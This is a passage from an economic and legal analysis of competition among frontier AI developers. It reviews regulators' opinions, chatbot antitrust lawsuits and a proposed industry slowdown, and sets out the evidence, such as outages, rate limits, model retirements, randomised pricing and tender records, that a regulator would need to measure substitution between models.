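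France's Autorité de la concurrence focused on AI developers' suppliers. In its 2023 opinion on cloud computing, it examined obstacles to switching providers, such as fees for moving data out. In its June 2024 opinion on generative AI, it warned about developers' dependence on Nvidia's chips and software, and about investments such as Microsoft's in OpenAI. It largely set aside competition for consumers and did not measure substitution between models.

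In a January 2025 report, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic, could make it harder for the two developers to change cloud suppliers and could limit other developers' access to computing. The staff used private information about the partnerships that the FTC had ordered companies to provide. Their warnings concern how developers obtain computing, whereas the price of a frontier model depends on customers switching between developers.

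Two later US inquiries concern other questions. The FTC probe confirmed in September 2026 is about harm to consumers, and the reported inquiry into Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, a site where developers share open-weight models, is about chips and distribution.

The European Union can regulate large digital companies without first measuring substitution. Its Digital Markets Act imposes duties on companies that the European Commission designates for particular services, usually because they have enough users. *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed* (Constantin, 2026) reports that virtual assistants are on the list of services, but that the Commission has never designated one. In April 2026 the Commission reviewed the law, called it "well-suited" to the rise of AI and saw no need to amend it. A designation would show that an assistant was large and important to businesses,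 but not that its owner charged more than the competitive price.

### Chatbot markets proposed in court

Plaintiffs in US lawsuits have gone further than the authorities by proposing specific markets. Elon Musk's companies X Corp and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in Texas in August 2025 over Apple's decision to build ChatGPT into the iPhone. Their complaint, *xAI vs Apple and OpenAI* (2025), alleges that OpenAI has a monopoly in generative AI chatbots. In October 2025, ChatGPT users sued Microsoft, alleging that its agreement with OpenAI had kept prices high. Their complaint, *Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), proposes a market for consumer generative AI.

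| | X Corp and xAI | ChatGPT users |
|---|---|---|
| Area | United States, or the world as an alternative | United States |
| Products left out | Image generators, coding assistants, chatbots for a single industry, search engines | Open-source models that people run on their own computers |
| Evidence for the boundary | Product features, an OpenAI strategy document, industry sources | Press and industry reports, product features, production facilities |
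| ChatGPT's share | 85 percent in 2024, from an OpenAI executive's testimony | 82.65 percent in July 2025, from the analytics firm Statcounter |

In their complaint, X Corp and xAI invoke the hypothetical monopolist test. They argue that a single owner of all chatbots could profitably raise prices because too few customers would switch to search engines or other AI tools. They support this by comparing what the products can do, but they don't estimate how many people would switch. The usual test of a 5 percent price increase would not apply to most ChatGPT users, because they pay nothing.

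The plaintiffs' more direct evidence is an OpenAI plan to double the price of its Plus subscription over four years. They argue that the plan would not be feasible unless OpenAI had power over prices across the market. Doubling in four years is an increase of about 19 percent a year, which would be striking for an unchanged product. But a competitive firm could also charge more for a much better product, or for one that had become more expensive to run. The plan is also weaker evidence than a price increase that customers have accepted.

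The ChatGPT users rely on practical signs that the Supreme Court allowed in *Brown Shoe*, such as industry recognition and distinctive features. They exclude locally run models from their market because most people's computers cannot run a frontier model, but people can use an open-weight model through a host. The users themselves treat DeepSeek as a competitor in the market, and they say in their complaint that its arrival in early 2025 substantially eroded OpenAI's protection from price competition.

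A court's choice of market could change which company appears to lead. In Statcounter's figures for July 2025, Claude had 0.91 percent of chatbot use, and ChatGPT's share was about 90 times as large. Among the businesses in Ramp's sample three months later, OpenAI had only about two and a half times as many customers as Anthropic, which has since overtaken it. X Corp and xAI also exclude coding assistants from their market definition, although programming accounts for much of the demand for frontier models. A court could therefore find that OpenAI dominates chatbots without ruling on the API prices that fell in 2026.

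No court in either case has found that such a market exists. Judge Mark Pittman let the Texas suit proceed in November 2025 but said his order was not a judgment on its merits (BNN Bloomberg, *Apple and OpenAI must face X Corp’s lawsuit for now*, 2025). In September 2026 X Corp and xAI, by then called SpaceXAI, settled their claims against Apple but continued their case against OpenAI (Katz, *Elon Musk’s X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*, 2026). The settlement is not evidence for or against OpenAI's market power. The court later refused to let OpenAI see the confidential settlement because it was not relevant to the remaining claims (Law360, *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*).

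The judge in the ChatGPT users' case dismissed their antitrust claim in September 2026, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. Musk also has antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft in California, and a July 2026 order may allow the court to consider them (Swift and Wilts, 2026, *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*).

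### Models without a market price

All these assessments and lawsuits are about products for sale, but a developer may keep its most capable model for its own use or offer it only to selected customers. Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos models to a select group of companies, citing cybersecurity. The OECD gives this as an example of how early partnerships with large companies can create switching costs and an undue competitive advantage.

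A price test cannot be applied to a model that nobody can buy, because the model has no price to raise by 5 percent and no sales to lose. The OECD's frontier also excludes withheld models, because the OECD draws it from models available through an API. Competition among the models on sale could therefore intensify while one developer kept the best capability to itself.

The harm from selective access may also appear in a different market. Suppose two security companies compete to find flaws in software. The first has access to a restricted model and finds 100 flaws a month, while the second uses the best model on general sale and finds 60. The second may lose its customers even if it pays a low price for its model, and data on model prices would not show why.

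Anthropic's stated reason, caution about misuse, may still be a good one, since a model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. An authority could look at which companies Anthropic refused. The explanation would be less convincing if some of them had security as good as that of the chosen partners. The OECD does not estimate how much the selected companies gained.

Capability and pricing power don't always go together. A developer a year ahead of everyone else could have little power over price if most customers were satisfied with last year's quality, while two developers with equally good models could have a lot if each avoided undercutting the other.

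### Cutting prices while discussing a slowdown

Market power includes the ability to keep quality below the competitive level, so developers could harm customers by agreeing to improve their models more slowly. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate in slowing AI development for safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Ten days later, OpenAI and Anthropic launched cheaper models within hours of each other.

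Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies on 18 September. The subscribers allege that the companies made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of paid subscriptions. They would have to prove that the public statements amounted to an agreement or resulted from one.

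Amodei had acknowledged the legal problem and suggested that the government issue a narrow waiver for some conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption before starting work. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that by October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The term "moat-digging" suggests that the administration thought the leading companies were trying to protect themselves from challengers.

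Discussion of joint limits continued in November, the month Anthropic cut the price of its Fable line. The Next Web reported that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed on 30 November that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability.

An agreement among developers to slow down could harm customers even while prices fell. Suppose a model scores 100 on some measure of performance and costs $10, or 10 cents a point. Under competition, next year's model would score 200 and still cost $10, or 5 cents a point. The developers instead agree to slow down, and next year's model scores 150 and costs $9, or 6 cents a point. The list price has fallen by 10 percent and the quality-adjusted price by 40 percent, but customers pay 20 percent more per point than they would have without the agreement.

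This calculation leaves out safety, and customers might still be better off if the slower pace made the models safer. The effect on concentration would depend on who had to slow down. If the limits applied only to the leaders, other developers could catch up. If they applied to everyone, or required safeguards that small developers could not afford, the leaders might keep their advantage for longer.

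### Measuring capability itself

To judge whether capability is concentrated, a regulator would need to look at developers' computing capacity, their lead over rivals and their terms of access, as well as their prices.

| Measure | What a regulator would record | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | The chips and data centres each developer controls, and how much of that capacity it uses for training | Some developers get more capability from the same computing |
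| Lead over rivals | The time between one developer reaching a level of performance and the next developer reaching it | The best models may be unreleased, and benchmarks miss some abilities |
| Terms of access | Who may use a model, from what date, at what price and for which purposes | Safety may justify some restrictions |

The OECD's evidence on computing does not yet show how concentrated access to computing is among individual AI developers. The OECD compares countries' data-centre capacity in megawatts of electrical power, and acknowledges that some of this power runs cooling and other equipment. It estimates investment in AI development firm by firm but adds the figures up by country. Nvidia's share of chip sales measures concentration among chip sellers, whereas concentration among developers depends on who can use the chips.

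Release dates can understate a developer's lead. Suppose one developer finishes a model in January, uses it for its own research and starts selling it in July. A rival finishes an equally good model in August and sells it immediately. The release dates show a one-month lead, but the first developer had the capability seven months before its rival. If it used that time to build a better successor, its next lead could be longer. The OECD lists self-improving AI among the features that could make leadership in foundation models durable.

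Terms of access are the easiest of the three to check because they are written in contracts. A regulator could compare the terms a developer offers its investors and cloud partners with those it offers their competitors, including how early each gets a new model. It could also check whether customers may use a model to build competing products. A developer that gave its best model only to its partners could pass its lead on to them, even if every model on its public price list became cheaper. If it sold that model to everyone at the same time, it would still lead in capability but would not control who benefited.

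## Outages, experiments and surveys that could measure substitution

A regulator needs three numbers to test whether two developers' models form a market: the share of sales one developer loses when it alone raises its price, the share of those lost sales that goes to the other developer (the diversion ratio), and the profit margin. Developers publish none of these for their frontier models.

### A joint price rise

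Developers A and B each sell 100 units at $10, with a marginal cost of $4, as in the earlier example. This time, if A alone raises its price by 5 percent, it loses 12 percent of its sales, and 60 percent of those lost sales go to B. B's customers would respond the same way if B alone raised its price.

The break-even loss is still 5 / (5 + 60), or 7.7 percent. A loses more than that, so its profit falls from $600 to 88 × $6.50 = $572.

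If both developers raise their prices, the customers who would have switched between them have no reason to. Each developer loses only the remaining 40 percent of the original 12 percent loss, or about 4.8 percent of its sales, and earns 95.2 × $6.50 = $618.80. The joint rise is therefore profitable, so A and B form a market. It would be profitable at any diversion ratio above about 36 percent.

These numbers may also be a sign of coordination. A's own-price elasticity is about 12 / 5 = 2.4. If A sets its price independently, that elasticity implies a margin of about 42 percent, well below the 60 percent margin. Either A and B expect to follow each other's prices, or the regulator has mismeasured something.

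### Repeating the test from a competitive price

Now suppose only 25 percent of A's lost sales go to B. After a joint rise, each developer loses 9 percent of its sales, which is more than the break-even loss of 7.7 percent. The rise is unprofitable, so the regulator would add more products to the market. If $10 is already well above the competitive price, adding them would repeat the Cellophane mistake.

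Suppose cost records show that a price of $6 would cover average cost, including training. The regulator should then test a rise from $6 to $6.30. The margin at $6 is 33 percent, so the break-even loss of sales is 5 / (5 + 33), or 13 percent. If demand follows a straight line, each developer would sell 172 units at $6 and lose 5.4 of them, about 3 percent, after the rise. Even if customers were as sensitive to price at $6 as they are at $10, the loss would be only 9 percent. Both losses are below 13 percent, so the rise would be profitable and A and B form a market after all.

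The second test takes more data. To work out the $6 price, the regulator needs each developer's costs, including how much training and research to assign to each model. It also needs to know how much customers would buy near that price, because the straight line is only a guess. Deep price cuts could reveal this if quality stayed the same, as could randomised discounts. If other products are overpriced too, the regulator has to estimate demand with their prices also at competitive levels.

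A regulator can sometimes skip the second test. If a joint price rise is profitable even from an inflated price, it would normally be profitable from a lower one, because customers usually become less sensitive to price as it falls. But if developers are selling below cost, a profitable rise from today's price may only bring the price closer to cost.

### Sources of evidence

The table compares the evidence a regulator could collect. The last column says whether it remains reliable if today's price is already too high.

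| Evidence and design | What it estimates | Main bias | Reliable if today's price is too high? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price change by one seller: compare its sales and its rivals' before and after | Elasticity and diversion ratio | Quality or demand may change at the same time | Only if the change is a deep cut |
| Outage: follow each customer's requests to every service | Customers' second choices | Only customers with another account can move quickly | Partly, because it misses customers who have already left |
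| Rate limit: compare customers who reach a usage cap with those who nearly do | Second choices of heavy users | Heavy users are unusual | Partly, for the same reason |
| Model retirement: track which model replaces the old one | Diversion from one model | The developer usually offers a successor | Partly, for the same reason |
| Regional withdrawal: compare the region with similar ones | Second choices over months | Regions may have different rivals | Partly, for the same reason |
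| Randomised prices or defaults on a routing service | Elasticity, diversion ratio and the pull of the default | Customers of routing services switch unusually easily | Only with deep discounts |
| Choice survey with hypothetical prices | Demand at prices nobody has charged | People misjudge what they would do | Yes, if the answers are accurate |
| Tender and win-loss records | The closest rival for each contract | Sales staff may record the wrong reason for a loss | Partly, if the number of bidders varies |
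| Internal pricing documents | Sales the company expected to lose | Authors may write to persuade colleagues | Partly, if they include forecasts at lower prices |
| Switching costs: time and money spent on leaving | The saving a customer needs before it moves | Costs vary widely between customers | Yes, but they don't show who would leave |

### The case against Meta

US courts have accepted imperfect evidence of this sort. On 18 November 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected the FTC's claim that Meta had illegally maintained a monopoly, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC's Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms* (2025). The FTC had proposed a market for apps for keeping up with friends, consisting of Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and the little-used MeWe. The court added TikTok and YouTube, for reasons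 explained in its *Memorandum Opinion* (2025).

Because the apps are free, the court asked whether a single owner of Facebook and Instagram would make them about 5 percent worse than they would be under competition. Nobody had measured this directly. The court thought the best evidence of users' alternatives was an experiment by John List, an expert witness for Meta. He tracked app use on 6,000 people's phones for four weeks, then offered a randomly chosen group $4 for each hour they cut from using Facebook or Instagram. The others received a fixed payment. Over the next four weeks, the offer reduced use by about two thirds.

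YouTube gained the most time from people who turned away from Facebook, followed by Instagram and TikTok. Because people already spent a lot of time on YouTube, List divided each app's share of the freed time by its earlier share of people's time. The ratio was 4 for Instagram, 2.7 for TikTok, 2.1 for YouTube and 1.9 for Snapchat. A regulator would need a similar correction for chatbots, because ChatGPT would probably attract many of a rival's users through its size alone.

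The court also considered four occasions when an app became unavailable.

| Event | Effect on other apps |
|---|---|
| YouTube went offline for 90 minutes in 2018 | Time on Facebook rose 7 percent |
| India banned TikTok in 2020 | After nine months, time had risen by over 60 percent on Facebook and 150 percent on Instagram |
| Meta's apps went offline for several hours in 2021 | TikTok gained the most time, then YouTube. Snapchat gained less than a third as much as TikTok |
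| TikTok went offline in the United States for half a day in January 2025 | Use rose by 58 or 72 percent on Instagram, depending on the measure, and by 10 or 12 percent on Facebook |

List compared India with a weighted average of countries whose earlier usage had followed the same pattern. Over the same nine months, time on Facebook in India did not change and time on Instagram rose by about 25 percent.

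The court acknowledged that none of this evidence tested the effect of a small price rise. Bans and outages remove a product entirely, the outages and List's experiment were short, and India is a different market. It ruled for Meta partly because all the evidence pointed to substitution and the FTC had offered no empirical evidence of its own on the question. Meta had also spent about $4 billion in a year on Reels, its answer to TikTok, which it would hardly have done unless it feared losing users.

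The FTC objected that relying on this evidence committed the Cellophane fallacy. The court replied that the fallacy would not change which apps were the closest substitutes, and that an outage takes the product away rather than slightly raising an already high price. It added that the fallacy is a risk only if Meta is a monopolist, which the FTC had not shown. That last argument would be circular if a monopoly could be proved only by defining the market, but the court had already looked for direct proof in Meta's profits and the quality of its apps and found none.

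The court was right that outages avoid part of the problem, but they don't measure how customers would respond to a price rise, which matters most. Suppose 100 customers use a model. After a 5 percent price rise, ten would leave, two for a rival frontier model and eight for a cheap open-weight one. During an outage, all 100 have to do something else, and 74 choose the rival frontier model. The diversion ratio to the rival is then 74 percent in the outage but only 20 percent after the price rise. The outage also doesn't show that only ten customers would leave if the price rose.

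Three of the four events removed a competitor of Meta's, but the question was where Meta's own users would go. ITIF's *Economic Experiments Weaken FTC's Case Against Meta* (2025), a think-tank commentary published before the ruling, argued that substitution generally runs in both directions. The shares of customers who would switch can still differ greatly. If 60 of a small developer's 100 customers would move to a large developer, and 60 of the large developer's 1,000 customers would move to the small one, the diversion ratios are 60 percent and 6 percent.

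### When AI services become unavailable

Outages of AI services are frequent but short. Outage.Report's *Is ChatGPT down?* counted 22 incidents in the 12 months to September 2026, lasting about an hour on average. A company can't approve a new supplier in an hour, so such outages mostly show which customers already have an account elsewhere. Many customers without one will wait for service to return.

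Outages can't be used to measure diversion between services that fail together, because users of one cannot move to the others. Schoon (2026) reported in *It's not just you; ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down* that all three services went down on 3 September 2026. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra the same day, which would also distort any comparison with normal use. Minute-by-minute records might still show whether one service failed first and its users then overloaded the others, which would be evidence of switching.

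Bans last longer than outages. Italy blocked ChatGPT for several weeks in 2023, and *Beyond Code* (2025) used the ban to study software developers. If many of them had switched to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, the ban should have done less harm to projects that Copilot covered. The effects were similar for projects it did not cover, so the study found no evidence of substantial switching to Copilot. The test was indirect, since the study did not track anyone's use of Copilot. The result is also weak evidence about 2026, because Italian programmers had few alternatives at the time of the ban.

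The most detailed evidence comes from retired models, which stop answering requests on a set date. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched public software projects on GitHub for changes that replaced retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Of the 2,236 changes that named a replacement, 8 percent switched to another developer's model, between 68 and 74 percent stayed with the same developer, and 16 percent added a second developer. Projects whose software had broken were no more likely to switch developers.

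This doesn't prove that customers are captive, because a retirement removes only one model and leaves the developer's others on sale, usually including a recommended successor. A regulator studying competition between developers should look for retirements with no comparable successor, or for customers who lost access to all of a developer's models at once.

Rate limits could provide a better experiment. Suppose a subscription allows 1,000 requests a week. Customers who reach the cap on Thursday must wait, pay more or use a rival, while similar customers who have made 950 requests by then can carry on. If the first group's use of a rival rises more on Friday than the second group's, the difference measures switching. Developers apply such limits every day, so a regulator could study thousands of cases without asking developers to change prices.

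### Price changes and experiments

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, studied how models' shares of use on OpenRouter changed after developers of closed models changed a list price, which they did in only 4.8 percent of the months a model was on sale. They estimate that a 1 percent price rise eventually cuts a model's share by about 0.87 percent (95 percent confidence interval 0.36 to 1.49). Comparing different models at different prices gives about 0.7 percent. Working backwards from reported margins gives 1.4 to 1.9 percent, but this assumes that developers charge their most profitable price, which is part of what a regulator wants to find out.

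The range is too wide to decide the question. A 5 percent price rise would reduce a model's sales by 3.5 percent at an elasticity of 0.7 and by 9.5 percent at an elasticity of 1.9. With a break-even loss of 7.7 percent, a single model would be its own market at the lower estimate but not at the higher one.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to use DeepSeek's launch of very cheap models in January 2025 as a source of price changes. But other developers' list prices barely moved, and the same calculation gave similar results for other eight-week periods. The calculation was measuring ordinary price differences between models, which also reflect quality.

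For a regulator, the most useful result from Zhang and colleagues may be the speed of switching. They estimate that about a third of customers' eventual response to a change arrives within three weeks and two thirds within about two months. Their formula implies that only 12 percent arrives in the first week. In the example of developers A and B, A's eventual 12 percent loss would be only about 1.4 percent after a week, and a regulator who measured it then would wrongly conclude that A's customers were captive. The charts of model launches by Demirer and colleagues cover about 20 days after each launch, so they would show roughly a third of the switching.

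A seller may hold its price down because of this delay. Nelson and White note that a monopolist may charge a price at which short-run demand is inelastic, because a higher price would drive customers away in the long run. Inelastic short-run demand is therefore weak evidence that developers are selling below cost.

More elaborate statistics can't make up for a lack of price changes. *Demand Estimation for Rationally Inattentive Consumers* (2026) compares two demand models. In a standard logit model, a price rise for one product always increases demand for the others. In a model that allows for buyers' limited attention, 97.7 percent of the estimated cross-price effects were negative. Because the choice of model can reverse the sign of a cross-price elasticity, a regulator needs to observe diversion directly.

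A routing service, which sends each request to one of many models, could measure substitution with a randomised experiment. It could offer some customers 10 percent off one developer's model, offer others 40 percent off, and keep a control group at the normal price. Because customers are assigned at random, any later difference between large groups would be an effect of the price. The 40 percent discount would show demand at a price that may be closer to the competitive one.

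The service could also randomise its default model. If nine in ten customers keep whichever model they start with, a developer can gain sales by becoming the default without offering the best price.

Sellers choose their prices and products according to what customers value, so past sales rarely reveal the effect of price. For this reason, *Prediction-Assisted Pricing and Admission for LLM APIs with Stochastic Token Consumption* (2026) recommends at least one randomised phase. It advises randomising separately by customer segment and time period, and warns against recording a refusal when a technical fault stopped the offer from appearing.

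Li and colleagues used routing records to estimate that sending about 1.5 million requests for an open-weight model through a routing service cost 37.8 percent less than the official price. They caution that this comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised test and does not prove that the hosts' answers were equally good.

An experiment on a routing service would still miss most businesses, but developers could run the same test on direct customers by randomising renewal discounts. The test should last at least four months, because nearly 90 percent of the response would have occurred by then if Zhang and colleagues are right about its speed.

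### Surveys, bids and internal documents

Researchers can use a survey to ask buyers about prices that no seller has ever charged. In a choice survey, buyers see several sets of models with different prices, speeds and test scores, and pick one model from each set. The researchers vary the prices at random and estimate demand from the choices. The regulator could include the $6 price from the earlier example, which may not appear in any sales record.

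Survey respondents don't have to act on their answers, so they may claim to be more willing to switch than they are. Researchers can check for this by including today's prices in the survey and comparing the market shares it predicts with the real ones. The survey should also include whoever signs the contract, because a programmer who prefers one model may have no say in what the company buys.

Most surveys about AI use don't ask about price. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found that only 17.6 percent of respondents used a single chat service and interpreted this as a sign of low switching costs. But people who use several services wouldn't necessarily move work between them after a price rise, and the same is true of businesses that pay both Anthropic and OpenAI. The sample was also small. Of the 14 people who had switched to Claude as their main tool, 11 came from ChatGPT, which is compatible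 with a true share anywhere from about 49 to 95 percent.

In the Meta case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia gave little weight to surveys about why people used each app. Many of the surveys were years old, and their results were mixed. The FTC's survey expert also said he had not studied how users would respond to a price change.

Tender records show large customers' actual purchasing decisions. If B was the runner-up in 60 of the 100 contracts that A won, B is probably A's closest rival for that kind of customer. Winning prices are even more informative because they can show how much B's bidding lowers A's price. If A offers a 20 percent discount when B also bids and 5 percent when B doesn't, B's presence saves the customer about 15 percent of the list price.

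A regulator could compare AI prices between contracts with one, two or three bidders, since it can't compare them between cities as the FTC did for office-supply stores. It would have to compare customers of similar size, because a large customer may attract more bidders and also get a bigger discount for buying more.

Internal documents can show how much substitution a company measured or expected. Meta estimated that TikTok had cut time on Facebook by 4 to 7 percent among active users, and by 17 to 26 percent among those who had downloaded TikTok. Anthropic's papers on its August 2026 decision to drop Sonnet 5's planned price rise might contain forecasts of how many customers it would lose and whether they would go to OpenAI, to an open-weight model or to a cheaper Claude model. Because of the Cellophane problem, forecasts for a range of prices, with the margin at each, would be much more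 useful than emails about fierce competition.

### The cost of leaving

Kim counted the lines of code that projects added when they replaced a retired model. The median was 6 lines for software that only sends prompts, 63 for agents, 155 for systems that search a company's documents and 693 for projects that had fine-tuned a model (trained it further on their own data). Most of these projects stayed with the same developer, so switching to another developer's model may take more work.

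For simple software, then, rewriting code is a small obstacle to switching models. Kim found that only 4.5 percent of the changes mentioned a set of tests for checking the new model's answers. A hospital or bank would have to be more careful, and testing could cost it far more than rewriting code. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), on users who campaigned to keep OpenAI's GPT-4o, suggests that habits matter too, because ways of working built around one model may not transfer to another that does the same job.

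The same switching cost deters small customers more than large ones. Suppose moving to a rival costs $30,000 in staff time. A customer that spends $2,000 a month would save $100 a month by avoiding a 5 percent price rise, so the move would take 25 years to pay for itself. A customer that spends $200,000 a month would recover the cost in three months.

Prepaid contracts can keep even large customers from switching. If the second customer has already paid for the next six months, leaving now would waste $1.2 million to save $60,000. A price test during those months would make demand look almost completely inelastic. The regulator should therefore record when each contract ends and measure switching among customers whose contracts have expired.

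### Different customers and tasks

An average can hide customers who have no good substitute. The next table shows the share of sales a hypothetical developer loses in each customer group after a 5 percent price rise. Its margin is 60 percent in every group, so the break-even loss is again 7.7 percent.

| Customers | Share of sales | Loss within the group | Would a rise for this group alone pay? |
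|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents | 50% | 4% | Yes |
| Simple text work | 30% | 30% | No |
| Regulated users, such as banks | 20% | 1% | Yes |
| All customers | 100% | 11.2% | No |

If the developer has to charge everyone the same price, customers with simple text work protect the others from price increases because they can switch models more easily. That protection no longer extends to other customers if the developer can set separate prices, through private discounts or a dedicated coding product. Coding agents and regulated users may then each be a separate market.

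There is good evidence that customers' priorities depend on the task. Zhang and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation improvement in a model's capability multiplied its use on OpenRouter by about 21 in programming and by less than 2 in trivia. A coding customer may therefore reject a cheap model that would be good enough for answering trivia questions.

Zhang and colleagues had too little price variation to estimate a separate price response for each task, so they assumed the same response for all tasks. Aubakirova and colleagues only inferred from usage patterns that businesses will pay more for critical work. A regulator could test this by grouping customers by task before an experiment and randomising prices within each group.

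### Testing a fall in quality

A developer with market power may make its product worse instead of more expensive. It could slow down its answers, lower the usage cap or quietly send requests to a weaker model.

The break-even calculation still works. Suppose A keeps its price at $10 but saves 50 cents a unit by using less computing. Its profit per unit rises from $6 to $6.50, as it would after a 5 percent price rise, so A again breaks even if it loses 7.7 percent of its sales. The regulator then has to find out how many customers would leave or use the service less.

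A developer could randomly give some users slower answers or a weaker default model and track what they do. The effect of a lower usage cap is harder to interpret because a cap reduces use even if nobody is dissatisfied, so a better measure there is how much more these users turn to other services. In a comparable test from the Meta case, which improved the service instead of degrading it, people who received Facebook without advertisements used it only 7 percent more.

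Secretly making a product worse could harm people who rely on it. List's design avoids this because his participants knew about the payment and could ignore it. A regulator could recruit ChatGPT users, record which AI services they use for a month, and then pay a random half for each hour or task they move away from ChatGPT. The results would show what they switch to, but not how many would leave after a small decline in quality.

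### The minimum evidence for a finding

In order of importance, a regulator would need:

1. **Prices, sales and costs.** Each developer would supply monthly figures for every model, including discounts, serving costs and training costs. The regulator needs the prices customers paid, because list prices can mislead. He and colleagues found that one host charged direct customers a price that varied over time while customers of a reseller paid a fixed rate.
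2. **Records that follow customers between sellers.** These would come from developers, clouds and resellers, with customers' names replaced by matching codes. Public totals are a poor substitute. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) used licensed records of individual OpenRouter users and found that four of Demirer and colleagues' main results changed.
3. **A randomised price test.** It should include deep discounts and report results separately for each main group of customers.
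4. **Tender records and internal forecasts.** These cover large customers with private contracts, whom an experiment may miss.
5. **Outages, rate limits and retirements.** A regulator could use these to check the diversion ratios from the other sources.
6. **Surveys and studies of switching costs.** These help to explain why customers stay and to estimate demand at untested prices.

Any reliable finding would need the first two. To conclude that rivals constrain a developer, the regulator should also have evidence from a price test or from tenders that raising its price 5 percent above the competitive level would lose the developer money in every large group of customers. To conclude that the developer has market power, the regulator should find that such a rise would be profitable and that the developer's prices have stayed well above average cost, including training, for more than one generation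 of models. Outages and surveys alone could not support either conclusion.

Existing laws cover most of this list. In the United States, the FTC can order companies to file reports even when it does not suspect them of breaking the law, and it used this power to study AI partnerships. In antitrust investigations, the European Commission can demand records, inspect offices and fine companies for misleading answers. The second item is difficult because several companies would have to hand over confidential data in a form that lets the regulator match their customers.

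Few authorities can order a company to run a price experiment. The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 comes closest, because it lets the CMA require the large digital firms it covers to change their usual conduct or carry out a test. Elsewhere, a regulator would probably need a developer or routing service to volunteer.
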